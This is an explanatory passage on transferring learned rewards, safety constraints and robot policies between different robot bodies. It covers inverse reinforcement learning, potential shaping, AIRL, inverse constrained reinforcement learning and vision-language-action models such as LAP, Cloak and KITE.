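In Range's study of dogs, the two demonstrations differed both in whether the demonstrator's mouth was occupied and in whether a ball was present, so it was unclear which difference had influenced the observers' choices. Kaminski's group later separated the two by hanging the ball from the box.

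## A reward and a safety rule moved to a simulated robot with disabled legs

Engineers who want a machine to learn from a demonstrator face a more general form of the lamp problem. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses recordings of behaviour to find a reward that would make that behaviour a good choice. A new agent can then train on that reward and find its own way to earn it. A reward may transfer to a new body better than a policy, because a policy consists of commands for the old body, whereas a reward can leave the commands open. But many different rewards explain the same behaviour, and some of them depend on the body that produced it.

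### Two rewards that fit the same robot

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of three squares, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with its goal at square 2. Action a moves it one square to the right, action b moves it one square to the left, and walls stop it at both ends. The robot always chooses a. A reward for being at the goal and a reward for taking action a would each explain everything it does.

Now someone rewires the robot so that *a* moves it left and *b* moves it right. An agent that trains on the first reward learns to choose *b* and reaches the goal. An agent that trains on the second keeps choosing *a* and earns a perfect score while staying at the left wall.

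The second reward may look contrived, but a standard transformation called *potential shaping* can produce it from the first. Let s be the current state, s′ the next state, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and set

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a long run the added terms cancel, because each step subtracts what the previous step added. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the agent cannot change it because s₀ is the starting state. Shaping therefore never changes which behaviour is best, though it can speed up learning by rewarding progress. Because the best behaviour stays the same, demonstrations from one body cannot reveal whether the demonstrator's reward was r or r̂.

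In the corridor, let the true reward be 1 for every step that starts at the goal, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be the total reward that the best behaviour will earn from each square, which comes to 8.1, 9 and 10. The shaped reward on the original robot is then:

| Square | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.71 |
| 2 (goal) | 0 | −0.90 |

Since a always earns 0 and b always earns a penalty, "reward the goal" has turned into "reward action a".

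The shaping formula is still harmless on the rewired robot if s′ is the square the robot really reaches. It stops being harmless when the learner stores r̂ as a function of s and a alone, as the table does. Each entry then contains Φ(T(s, a)), where T(s, a) is the state to which the old body would have moved. If the new body moves to T′(s, a) instead, the reward is wrong by

γ [Φ(T(s, a)) − Φ(T′(s, a))],

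and these errors do not cancel. At square 0, for example, action a should now cost 0.81, but the table still gives it 0. The desert ant on stilts made a similar error when it used a distance recorded in the strides of its old legs.

### A reward that leaves out the actions

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep the old body's dynamics out of the reward by making it depend only on the state. In their method, usually shortened to AIRL, a classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the learner's, while the learner's policy improves until the classifier can't tell them apart. The classifier scores each step with

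f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

After training, g serves as the reward for the new body and h is discarded. The purpose of h is to absorb the shaping that would otherwise end up in g.

Fu and colleagues proved that g can match the true reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. The proof assumes that the demonstrator behaves optimally, that the environment is deterministic and *decomposable*, and that the true reward depends only on the state. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and decomposability requires a chain of links between every pair of states.

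A chess knight shows what can happen without this last condition. A knight lands on the opposite colour with every move, so no white square is linked to a black one. Suppose the learned reward contains an extra 0.9 on white squares and −1 on black ones, again with γ = 0.9. These extras add up to the same total over the knight's whole journey, whatever route it takes, so no demonstration by a knight could reveal them. A king, however, can stay on white squares by moving diagonally and collect the extra 0.9 on every move, so the reward fails on a different body even though it depends only on the state.

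Fu and colleagues overstate the converse when they say that a reward which works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. A shaped reward also works under all dynamics, as long as the agent computes it from the state it actually reaches.

The main test used the "ant", a standard simulated robot with four legs. The researchers learned a reward from an ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the damaged body. The intact ant had run with its body sideways to the direction of travel. With the state-only reward, the damaged ant learned to turn to face that direction and crawl on its hind legs.

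| What the damaged ant used | New training on the damaged body? | Average score over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | Yes | 315.5 |
| State-only reward from AIRL | Yes | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from an earlier method (GAN-GCL) | Yes | −43.4 |
| Action-based reward from GAN-GCL | Yes | −44.8 |
| Policy copied from the demonstrator (GAIL) | No | −58.8 |

The state-only reward from AIRL was the only learned reward that got the ant moving forwards, though the ant earned only about 41% of the score it reached with the true reward. The other rows are weaker evidence for leaving out actions than they seem, because GAN-GCL learned poorly even on intact robots and the copied policy had no chance to adapt to the damage. Comparing the two versions of AIRL is fairer. In small random worlds with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward and led to optimal behaviour after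 the dynamics changed, while the action-based version did only slightly better than acting at random.

Leaving actions out of the reward can also lower performance. On an intact "half-cheetah", a simulated runner, AIRL scored 1,840 with an action-based reward and 892 with a state-only one. A reward that ignores actions can't penalize effort, for instance.

A state-only reward can still depend on the body, because a simulated ant's state includes its joint angles and the reward could favour a particular posture. Transfer was easier in this experiment because the damaged ant had the same state variables as the intact one.

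### Demonstrations from more than one body

Several later studies found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly in some settings. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) attribute this more to the training algorithms than to the form of the reward. They replace decomposability with a condition on the rank of the matrix of transition probabilities minus the identity matrix, and argue that large random environments almost always meet this condition. They also report much better transfer when one algorithm learns the reward on the old body and a different one trains the policy on the new body.

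Their practical advice may be sound, but the theory is less reassuring. In a random environment with no further structure, a state can lead almost anywhere, whereas a robot's posture changes gradually. The knight also seems to be a counterexample. If it has some chance of making every legal move, it satisfies the rank condition, yet the bonus for white squares stays hidden.

Demonstrations from a second body can remove such ambiguities, much as a second demonstration without the blanket could show that the forehead didn't matter. If a king and a knight both demonstrate the same task, the king's moves will show that colour doesn't matter. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proved a general version of this. If the form of the reward is unrestricted, one demonstrator determines it only up to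 shaping, which is enough for small changes in the dynamics. Two demonstrators who share a reward but have sufficiently different dynamics can determine it well enough for any dynamics.

The less data there is, the more the two must differ. In one example, a world has two states, and the demonstrator wants to be in state 1. In the first version, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the demonstrator does. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it very slightly. With perfect knowledge of both demonstrators' policies, that slight effect would be enough to identify the reward. With a limited number of recordings, both demonstrators appear to act at random, and even the opposite of the true reward fits them well. An agent trained on the opposite reward does badly in a third world, where actions determine the next state. With limited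 data, two demonstrators therefore help little if neither has much control over what happens.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the dynamics for each new demonstration. A robotics laboratory, for example, might easily change an object's mass or friction, while every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Their algorithm first cycles through all the available dynamics to estimate the reward roughly. It then chooses the dynamics under which a demonstration should give the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

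With n rounds of demonstrations, the loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n across the available dynamics. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantee assumes that the true reward has the form

r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a),

where the algorithm learns the weights θ but a person supplies the features φ. If φ leaves out something the demonstrator cares about, the guarantee no longer applies.

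### A forbidden zone learned from an ant

Often the task is easy to write down and only the restrictions are hard to state. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* therefore takes the reward as given and infers what the demonstrator must have been avoiding. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a river with two bridges. The lower bridge is the shorter route to the goal, but a demonstrator takes the upper one because a lion is sitting on the lower. An agent that has never seen the lion can still infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge, because the demonstrator gave up reward to avoid it.

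The inference rests on a model of how likely each path τ is. With a set C of forbidden states and actions, a path that enters C has probability zero, and any other path has probability

P(τ | C) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z(C),

where r(τ) is the reward for the path, β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks high rewards, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(β r) over all the paths that are still allowed. Forbidding a path that the demonstrator avoided makes Z(C) smaller, and so makes the observed paths more likely. The effect is largest for paths with a high reward.

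Since nobody can check every possible C for a robot with continuous movements, Anwar and colleagues train a neural network ζ(s, a) to give values near 1 for allowed steps and near 0 for forbidden ones:

1. Train an agent to earn as much of the known reward as it can under the current rule, which at first forbids almost nothing in particular.
2. Compare its steps with the demonstrator's. Adjust the network so that ζ rises on the demonstrator's steps and falls on the agent's, following the gradient (average of ∇log ζ over the demonstrator's paths) − (average of ∇log ζ over the agent's paths).
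3. Train the agent again under the new rule, and repeat. When the agent behaves like the demonstrator, the two averages cancel and the rule stops changing.

They applied this to a simulated ant robot that earned reward for moving away from its starting point in any direction. Moving backwards is easier for the ant, so they forbade the region where x is less than −3. Using 45 demonstrations from an ant that obeyed this rule, the method trained a new ant to stay out of the region while earning about as much reward as the demonstrator.

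They then used the learned rule on two other robots. One was an ant with two legs disabled by setting the torque of their motors to zero. The other was a "point" robot with no legs, rewarded for circling anticlockwise at a distance of 10 from the origin. The rule forbids about 40% of that circle. Both robots learned new policies on their own bodies, so only the rule carried over. Each reached about the level of an expert given the true rule.

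In a footnote, Anwar and colleagues report that they learned the rule again for the point robot. The ant's state has 113 variables, most of which describe its own body and don't apply to a robot without legs, so the original network couldn't evaluate the point robot's states. For the new version, they again used the ant's demonstrations but gave the network only the position (x, y). The transfer therefore depended on a person deciding which part of the demonstrations concerned the world.

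### When the learned rule forbids too much

Anwar and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. The first trained a classifier once to distinguish the demonstrator's paths from those of an agent that knew no rule, and treated whatever looked unlike the demonstrator's as forbidden. The second adapted GAIL, a policy-copying method that Fu's group had also tested. On the original ant, the GAIL version did as well as the likelihood method.

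Neither simpler method broke the rule on the two new robots, so a count of violations alone would have made both look perfect, but they earned very little reward. They earned even less than an agent that ignored the rule, although that agent's run ended as soon as it crossed the line.

The learned rules evidently forbade too many harmless states and actions, perhaps because they included the demonstrator's habits. An ant that obeys the safety rule goes to different places from one that doesn't, but it may also hold its legs differently, and a classifier can use either difference to tell them apart. This does little harm on another intact ant, which can walk in the same way. An ant with two disabled legs can't, so the classifier may label nearly everything it does as forbidden. If a rule is based only on position, the only habit it can include is the demonstrator's route. Such a rule might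 wrongly forbid the point robot's circle, which passes through places the ant had no reason to visit.

The likelihood method can also have this problem. Suppose exp(β r) is 9 for the lower bridge, 1 for the upper bridge and 0.01 for a long detour, and the demonstrator crosses the upper bridge ten times.

| Forbidden paths | Probability of the ten crossings |
|---|---|
| None | about 1 in 10 billion |
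| Lower bridge | 0.905 |
| Lower bridge and detour | 1 |

The likelihood is highest when the rule forbids everything the demonstrator didn't do, including the safe detour. Anwar and colleagues counter this by adding a penalty for forbidding things. Forbidding the lower bridge improves the fit so much that it outweighs the penalty, but forbidding the detour doesn't. The learned rule therefore depends on the size of the penalty, which a person has to choose.

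*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) repeated both transfers with ten runs per method instead of five. The likelihood method again worked well, slightly behind the paper's own new method. The GAIL version again failed, but this time it broke the rule more often as well as earning less reward, so excessive caution can't be the whole explanation for its failures. Its poor transfer looks like a reliable finding, unlike its perfect compliance with the rule in 2021.

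Some methods deliberately forbid more than they need to. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) describes one that treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and limits the learner to mixtures of the paths it has seen. This is cautious for the same body, but a new body may be unable to follow any of those paths. The paper itself proposes learning one rule from several tasks, which makes it easier to tell a rule from a habit. A robot that avoids a place on the way to one goal may have had no reason to go there, but if it avoids the place on the way to many goals, a rule is more likely.

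*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that takes a confidence level from the user, such as 90%, and looks for a rule that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. With few demonstrations, the rule is very strict and the resulting policy is poor. More demonstrations allow a looser rule at the same confidence, and the algorithm can report when there are too few to reach a required level of reward. This helps to separate excess strictness due to scarce data from strictness the task requires. It doesn't by itself separate the rule from the demonstrator's body, because all demonstrations by one ant come from the same body.

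### A rule that includes the demonstrator's brakes

Even with unlimited data from a demonstrator with no odd habits, a learned rule can depend on the demonstrator's physical abilities. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver who must not hit a tree. The true rule forbids only the tree's location, but a careful driver also avoids every state from which a crash is inevitable, such as being two metres from the tree at full speed. The demonstrations contain neither kind of state, so the algorithm forbids both. Control engineers call this full set of states a *backward reachable tube*.

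The size of this set depends on the vehicle. For a car heading straight for a wall at speed v, with maximum braking c, a crash is inevitable once the distance to the wall is less than v²/(2c). At 20 m/s, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, and one limited to 4 m/s² needs 50 m. If the car with better brakes uses a rule learned on the other car, it will stay 50 m from the wall when 25 m would be enough.

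Transfer in the opposite direction, to a less agile robot, is easier. The car with weak brakes can use the 25 m rule if it plans ahead with a correct model of its own braking, because it will then slow down early enough to avoid breaking the rule later. Qadri and colleagues show that no excess caution arises if the demonstrator is agile enough to avoid the obstacle at the last instant, but they expect some if it is only moderately agile. However, if the new robot's commands are a subset of the demonstrator's, a perfectly learned rule shouldn't cause excess caution. Any path that keeps the new robot safe is also open to the demonstrator, so the demonstrator could stay safe from every state along it.

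The ant with disabled legs fits that description, because the intact ant could also have sent zero torque to two of its motors. Anwar's experiment therefore tested the easier direction. Learning the rule from the damaged ant and transferring it to the intact one would be an equally informative test.

Qadri and colleagues used a simulated car, a round obstacle and about 200 combinations of start and goal to check what the algorithm learns. The learned forbidden region nearly matched the obstacle for an agile car and was larger for a less agile one. In both cases it resembled the set of doomed states they computed separately. They worked out the consequences for transfer mathematically and did not train new robots on the old rules.

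Qadri and colleagues compare the difference between the true rule and the learned one to the difference between a reward and a *value function*, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state. The Φ in the corridor was a value function too. Learned rules and value functions both take the old body's dynamics into account, which makes them useful on that body but can make them misleading on a new one. As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning one rule from each of several bodies and forbidding only what all of those rules forbid. With the two cars, this would leave the 25 m rule, which still includes the better car's braking distance.

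### Who chooses the variables

Their other suggestion is to learn rules from features that don't depend on the dynamics, which is close to what Anwar and colleagues did with (x, y). Other methods also rely on a person to supply the features. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) describes an algorithm that learned from 32 simulated demonstrations to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15°, and then applied the rule to other objects. The algorithm infers one reward for the whole behaviour, attributes as much of it as possible to the task, and treats the rest as the rule. It achieved up to 72% higher success than the next best method in new situations, and also worked on a real robot arm. But the researchers chose the task features, here the positions of the tray and the goal, so a habit that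 these positions can't explain could end up in the rule.

*ILCL* (2025) learns rules about behaviour over time and transferred them to new, randomly generated environments. Every method compared received the same features, which were already related to the true rule. Such tests show that an algorithm can find the right rule when it is given suitable variables, which is easier than finding the variables. Baert and colleagues add that the usual benchmarks consist mostly of simple limits on location, so position is an obvious variable to choose.

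Even when a safety rule is written in terms of position, a person has to decide which parts of the body it covers. The pair (x, y) locates one point on a robot, so a much larger robot could keep that point at x = −2.9 while one of its legs reached well past the line. The leg may not matter if the line marks the edge of a cliff, but it would matter if there were a lion on the other side.

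## Robot policies that describe an action by the gripper's motion, by words or by contacts

Anwar and colleagues had to choose the variables (x, y) before a safety rule learned from a simulated ant could apply to a robot without legs. Engineers who want one policy to run on many robots must similarly choose how the policy describes an action.

Most such policies are now *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which take camera views and an instruction and output motion commands. A typical VLA works in three steps:

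1. An image encoder cuts each camera view into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. In π0.5, a widely used VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, a view of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 256 squares.
2. A large network, already trained on images and text, combines these numbers with the instruction and the robot's current state.
3. A smaller network called the action head produces a short run of future motions. The robot carries out some or all of them, takes new pictures and starts again.

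Many action heads start with random numbers and gradually turn them into a motion. The model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) does this in five steps, each a ← a + 0.2v, where a is the draft motion and v is the network's estimate of how to change it, given the images, the instruction and the robot's state.

A VLA learns by imitating recordings, mostly of people operating a robot by remote control, so by default it learns commands for that robot. In *Cloak*, Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026) trained π0.5 further on DROID, about 350 hours of recordings from one type of arm, the Franka Panda. For each moment, their model outputs eight numbers: seven joint positions and one gripper setting. An arm with six joints has no use for the seventh position. Another arm with seven joints could accept the command, but its links may have different lengths and its joint angles may be measured from different starting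 positions.

Sending changes in the joint angles, instead of the angles themselves, doesn't solve the problem. The two flat arms that drew a dot of ink need different changes to make the same movement. To move its pen 5 cm to the right of the dot, arm A turns its shoulder by +4.4° and its elbow by −13.9°, while arm B turns its own by +0.8° and −12.2°. If B starts with its pen on the dot and makes A's changes, the pen ends 2.7 cm from the target, an error of more than half the intended distance.

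The modern attempt to share data between robots started with Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration that in 2023 pooled recordings from many laboratories and trained policies called RT-X on them. The collaboration covered a few dozen types of robot and roughly aligned their actions by describing them as motions of the end-effector. *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, a 2026 survey by Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, still lists transfer between bodies among the open challenges.

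### Recording the gripper's motion without a robot

The simplest shared description is the gripper's change of position and orientation. Let the matrix T be the gripper's current pose relative to the robot's base, and let T̂ be the pose it should reach. The action is

a = T⁻¹ T̂,

which is the target pose as seen from the gripper. If someone measures both poses from a different base, each gains the same factor B on the left, and (BT)⁻¹(BT̂) = T⁻¹T̂, so the action doesn't change. A different convention for the gripper's own axes does not cancel in this way. If "forward" in one data set is "up" in another, the same numbers mean different motions, so Xiaomi's engineers gave every gripper in their data the same axes. Each robot still needs its own inverse kinematics.

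Since this description leaves out the robot's arm, the recordings can be made without one. With the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a person does the task using a handheld gripper fitted with a camera. Xiaomi collected more than 100,000 hours of such recordings in homes, shops, offices and factories. Another model split them into short clips and described what changed in each. The policy then learned to produce the gripper motion that would bring about the described change.

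The policy then trained in a second stage on about 10,000 hours of data, including more than 7,200 hours from Xiaomi's own robots, so the robots in the tests were not new to it. The tests do show whether motions recorded without a robot help a robot, because Xiaomi varied the amount of handheld data, up to 20,000 hours, and kept the second stage the same. Xiaomi tested four household tasks, such as putting away shoes, in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects.

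| Handheld data in the first stage | Average success on the robots |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

The robots never succeeded with the shoes without handheld data, but succeeded 75% of the time with 20,000 hours of it. More than half of that gain came from the first 2,500 hours. The improvement is strong evidence that much of the skill lies in the gripper's path and the camera's view of it, which a person's arm can produce as well as a robot's.

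Handheld data can also transfer to an arm that is missing from the training data. *LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called RDT2 that does this only if the new robot has the same gripper design and wrist camera arrangement as the handheld device, so the part that touches the object stays the same.

### Actions written as words

Zha and colleagues argue that a shared gripper frame is not enough, because the usual training damages what the large network has learned from images and text. That text included many sentences about moving things forward or to the left, but none of the arbitrary codes that many VLAs use for actions. Their method, LAP, therefore trains the network to predict actions as ordinary phrases, such as "move forward 5 cm" or "tilt forward 45 degrees".

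A simple program writes these phrases from existing recordings, so nobody has to label the recordings by hand. It adds up the gripper's motion over a short run of steps, rounds it to whole centimetres and degrees, and fills in a template with a verb, a direction, an amount and a unit. Half the phrases describe the motion relative to the robot's base and half relative to the gripper, and the prompt specifies which.

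The model uses words only during training because generating text is too slow for control. A separate action head uses the large network's internal features to produce continuous gripper motions 25 times a second. Zha and colleagues stop the action head's errors from altering the large network, so only the training on language shapes those features. The new robot needs a controller that converts gripper motions into joint movements.

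The researchers tested LAP on three robots it had not trained on: a Franka arm with a new gripper and camera mount, a six-joint arm called YAM, and a seven-joint Kinova arm. Each robot did two tasks from a set that included sorting objects into a basket, pulling a tissue from a box and pouring from a bowl, with 20 trials per task. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. LAP succeeded in more than 50% of trials on average, about twice the rate of the best alternative. The Franka robot was only partly new, since the training data contained many recordings from Franka arms.

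LAP is best compared with versions that had the same architecture, data and gripper-based actions but no phrases. One trained the large network on compressed action codes, and another didn't train it on actions at all. The better of these succeeded about half as often as LAP, so a shared gripper frame helps some skill transfer to a new robot, and the phrases add a good deal more. Writing actions as text isn't enough, because a version that wrote them as strings of digits learned to predict almost no movement.

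Publicly released VLAs scored zero on all three new robots. These scores may understate what the models had learned about the tasks, because some of them output commands in a form that suits only one arm. When Piseno and colleagues converted the joint commands of their own π0.5 model for the YAM arm, the model made considerable progress on most tasks.

LAP's precision is limited. When Zha and colleagues trained the YAM arm further to hang a roll of tape on a rack, they switched it back to joint commands because these gave finer control.

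### Hiding the gripper from its own camera

Piseno and colleagues point out that LAP's new robots all had two-jawed grippers of the same colour, so the view from a wrist camera barely changed. They argue that the wrist camera's view is the main obstacle to transfer. A gripper fills a large part of every wrist image, and a policy that has seen only one gripper can come to depend on its appearance.

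A method called Cloak removes the gripper from the image encoder's input. A program uses the robot's joint positions, a 3D model of the gripper and the camera's position to calculate which pixels the gripper covers. The encoder ignores every square of the image that is more than half covered. During training, the program also adds random shapes to the covered area and cuts random holes in it, so that the policy doesn't just learn to recognise the original gripper's outline.

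The policy still reads and writes joint positions for the Franka arm and its original gripper. A converter calculates where each command would have put the original gripper's two tips, then finds joint angles that put two tips of the new robot there. It does the reverse for the new robot's state before passing it to the policy. On a five-fingered hand, the converter uses the tips of the thumb and middle finger, and the gripper setting moves the whole hand between a fixed open pose and a fixed closed one.

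Each robot made 48 attempts with each policy, 12 for each of four kinds of task: picking up and placing, removing, moving, and folding or unfolding. The scores in the table give partial credit for completed steps, so they are higher than success rates would be.

| Average progress | π0.5 without a mask | LAP | Cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm, original gripper | 89.3% | 87.9% | 88.0% |
| Franka arm, new two-jawed gripper | 69.0% | 60.9% | 85.1% |
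| YAM arm and gripper | 69.5% | 68.5% | 86.3% |
| Franka arm, five-fingered Sharpa hand | 54.4% | 60.2% | 81.8% |

The fairest comparison is between the masked and unmasked versions of π0.5, which used the same converter on the new robots. The standard errors are mostly 3 to 5 points, so the masked version's advantage on all three robots is unlikely to be chance. LAP started from a different base model and learned from different data, so its lower scores are weaker evidence about the value of describing actions in words.

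Removing the wrist camera and leaving only an external one lowered the score on the original gripper to 36.5%, so the robot needs information from the wrist view. Removing the random changes to the outline hardly affected the score on the new two-jawed gripper, but lowered it on the five-fingered hand from 81.8% to 65.1%.

The second stage of training used data from only one kind of gripper and none from the new robots. But π0.5 had already learned from many robots, so the result doesn't show that recordings from a single body are enough. Piseno and colleagues also designed a camera mount for the Sharpa hand that put its fingers at roughly the same place in the image as the original gripper. Adjusting the new body to suit the policy is reasonable in practice, but it makes the test easier.

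### Predicting where the hand should touch

Tracking two fingertips is enough for pinching an object, but not for tasks that need several contacts at once. Wang, Jin and Fang (2026), in *KITE*, describe an action by the contacts it should produce. At each moment the intended interaction is a set

c = {(x₁, n₁), (x₂, n₂), …},

where each x is a point in space that some part of the hand should occupy, and n is the direction in which the hand's surface should face there. The set doesn't specify which finger goes to which point. An encoder compresses c into a fixed-length code z, because ordinary policies can't easily output a set whose size varies.

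One network, the policy, predicts the next z from camera data that show only the object. It never receives the demonstrator's joint angles. A second network, the decoder, is a learned body map that computes the hand's next joint positions from z and the hand's current joint positions.

The decoder learns from a geometric model of the hand, without any objects or tasks. A program puts the simulated hand in a random pose, picks some points on its surface and calculates where they are. Because the points come from a pose of the hand, the hand can make those contacts. The program then shifts the joints slightly, and the decoder learns to move the chosen points back to their original positions. Joints that don't affect those points stay where they are, so the decoder isn't rewarded for copying irrelevant movements.

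Wang and colleagues tested four tasks in simulation, with 100 attempts for each new body and three separately trained policies. They then ran the tasks on a real five-fingered Wuji hand, ten times each.

| Task | Demonstrator in simulation | New bodies in simulation | Average success | Real Wuji hand (demonstrator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing objects in a bin | Two-jawed gripper | Barrett, Allegro and Wuji hands | 81% | 8 of 10 (gripper) |
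| Pressing three keys | Wuji hand | Barrett and Allegro hands; gripper with a stick | 97% | 8 of 10 (human hand) |
| Lifting a bottle and pressing its pump | Wuji hand | Barrett and Allegro hands; gripper with a stick | 88% | 6 of 10 (human hand) |
| Turning a nut | XHand | Barrett, Allegro and Wuji hands | 79% (share of the demonstrator's rotation) | 7 of 10 (XHand) |

The hands have three to five fingers. The third body for the keys and the pump was a gripper with a separately driven stick. The gripper and stick divided between them the contacts that one hand had made in the demonstration, and they succeeded in 92% of attempts with the pump. A fixed matching of fingers to fingers could not have produced this division. A method with manually specified matches averaged 53% on the ten combinations it could handle, compared with 86% for KITE's decoder, when both used the demonstrator's recorded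 movements.

The results on the real hand are promising but imprecise, since 6 successes in 10 is consistent with a true rate from about 30% to 85%. Each task demonstrated by a person used a single recording, which a simulator expanded into 800 by moving the objects.

No demonstrations came from the new bodies, but the decoder had trained on geometric models of all of them. This counts as zero-shot transfer only if data generated from a body's design file don't count as data from that body. To test whether a hand could be added later, Wang and colleagues left the Wuji hand out of the original training. They then trained the decoder for another ten hours with the hand's geometric model included, without changing the policy. The Wuji hand placed objects successfully 80% of the time, compared with 82% when it had been included from the start.

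The decoder also works best when the hand starts near a suitable pose. When it replayed the demonstrator's contacts for placing objects, shifting the Wuji hand's starting position by 30 cm reduced success from 85% to 57%. The decoder had been trained to correct only small displacements, which would explain the drop.

### Controlling new robots out of the box

Some recent models are meant to run on a new robot with no further training. In *WLA³*, Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) credit Physical Intelligence's π0.7 (2026) with doing this, and they attribute it to training that gives the model many kinds of context along with its instructions. Their own model shares actions through codes learned from data.

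The company Dream Labs makes a broader claim in *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), which says that its model Dream-1 needs no data from a new robot, provided the robot has two arms with two-jawed grippers. Dream-1, released in October 2026, is a *world action model*, meaning that it predicts how the scene will change as well as how the robot should move. Its predecessor, DreamZero, needed 30 minutes of data from a new robot, according to *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). The company shows Dream-1 controlling 27 unfamiliar robots in simulation and some real ones, including the 18-year-old PR2.

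The simulated examples are up to five chosen recordings per robot, so they show that success is possible but not how often it happens. *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* (吕, 2026), a report for the business news outlet Yicai, gives the company's figure of 59% for the average task score. It adds that Dream-1 outputs only gripper poses and does not plan the whole arm's path. The model may therefore fail when there are obstacles, a joint reaches its limit, or the new arm moves very differently from those in training. The company offers further training on a few demonstrations for such cases.

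General models also compete with specialised robot models. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which Astra, a model that takes in text and images but was not built specifically for robots, beat leading VLAs at handling objects.

### The same motion with different fingers

Even if two robots carry out the same gripper motion perfectly, their fingers may touch different things. If a gripper follows the phrase "tilt forward 45 degrees" by turning about its wrist, fingertips at a distance L from the wrist end up 2L sin(22.5°) from where they started. If one gripper's fingers are 5 cm longer than another's, this distance is 3.8 cm greater, which is enough to knock over a cup.

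Describing the motion at the fingertips, as Cloak's converter does, removes this error, but the fingers can still close along different paths. The tips of a two-jawed gripper usually move toward each other in a straight line, while hinged fingers swing in an arc. If an 8 cm finger starts 30° from vertical and swings until it points straight down, its tip drops by 8(1 − cos 30°) ≈ 1.1 cm. A hinged hand that starts with its open fingertips just above a table would therefore press them into it while closing, but a two-jawed gripper in the same position would not.

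KITE avoids some of these problems by specifying the contacts. But it relies on the new body being able to make the same contacts as the demonstrator, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't produce a strategy better suited to the new body. For example, a person with large hands might lift a melon with one hand, but a robot with a small gripper would need to scoop it up or use two arms.

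Hiding the body makes it harder for a policy to choose such an alternative. Suppose one gripper opens to 10 cm and another to 6 cm, and each has to pick up a jar 8 cm wide. If masking and conversion make their camera views and joint positions look the same, the policy can't distinguish the grippers, however well it was trained, and must give both the same command. But the wider gripper can grasp the jar around its middle, while the narrower one should take it by the rim.

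Cloak's results with the five-fingered hand have the same limitation. The policy used the hand as a gripper with two tips, and Piseno and colleagues do not claim that it could turn an object within the hand. The mask can also cover part of an object near the fingers. The settings that keep the converter stable make the arm less likely to tilt, even for tasks where tilting would help.

One possible remedy is to give the policy a description of its body. Wang and colleagues compared KITE with GET-Zero, which takes the layout of a robot's joints as an input. GET-Zero averaged only 4% on the ten combinations it could handle. This doesn't show that such descriptions are useless, because GET-Zero had demonstrations from only one body for each task. Its input could indicate that a new hand had fewer fingers, but the demonstrations didn't show how that should change the hand's actions.

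## Learning the correspondence between human hands and different robots

For each format in the last section, a person decided what should match, such as the fingertips in Cloak. The alternative is to train one network on data from several bodies and let it learn which movements correspond. If that works, engineers don't have to solve the correspondence problem again for every new robot.

A network trained on both human hands and robot grippers may not learn how the two correspond. A large network can learn a separate solution for each and still imitate both well. The most direct test is to demonstrate a task with only one body and then check whether the network can do it with another.

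### Human video as data from one more robot

Human hands are an attractive second body to learn from because people can record themselves without a robot. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, further trained π0.5 on human video as if the person were another robot. People wore one camera on the head and one on each wrist. Software reconstructed the head camera's path and the positions of 17 points on each hand. The researchers used the palm, middle finger and ring finger to define a pose for each hand. The model learned to predict the hand's next poses relative to its current one, just as it does for a gripper. The head camera's path stood in for the movement of a mobile robot's base, and text labels described each short step of the task.

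The human data had no label for opening or closing the hand, which is hard to judge from video, so the model had to learn when to grip from robot data alone. Researchers had chosen the format for the rest of the motion, but the network still had to learn that a picture of a hand near a bottle and a picture of a gripper near a bottle can require the same motion. Training included no extra term to make it treat the two pictures alike.

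There were four tasks, with 14 hours of human video in total. Half of the training mixture was human video of the new situation, and half was robot data from the most similar task. The comparison model trained only on the robot data.

| Task | Shown only in human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting spice bottles on a rack | The kitchen used in the test | 32% | 71% |
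| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom used in the test | 25% | 50% |
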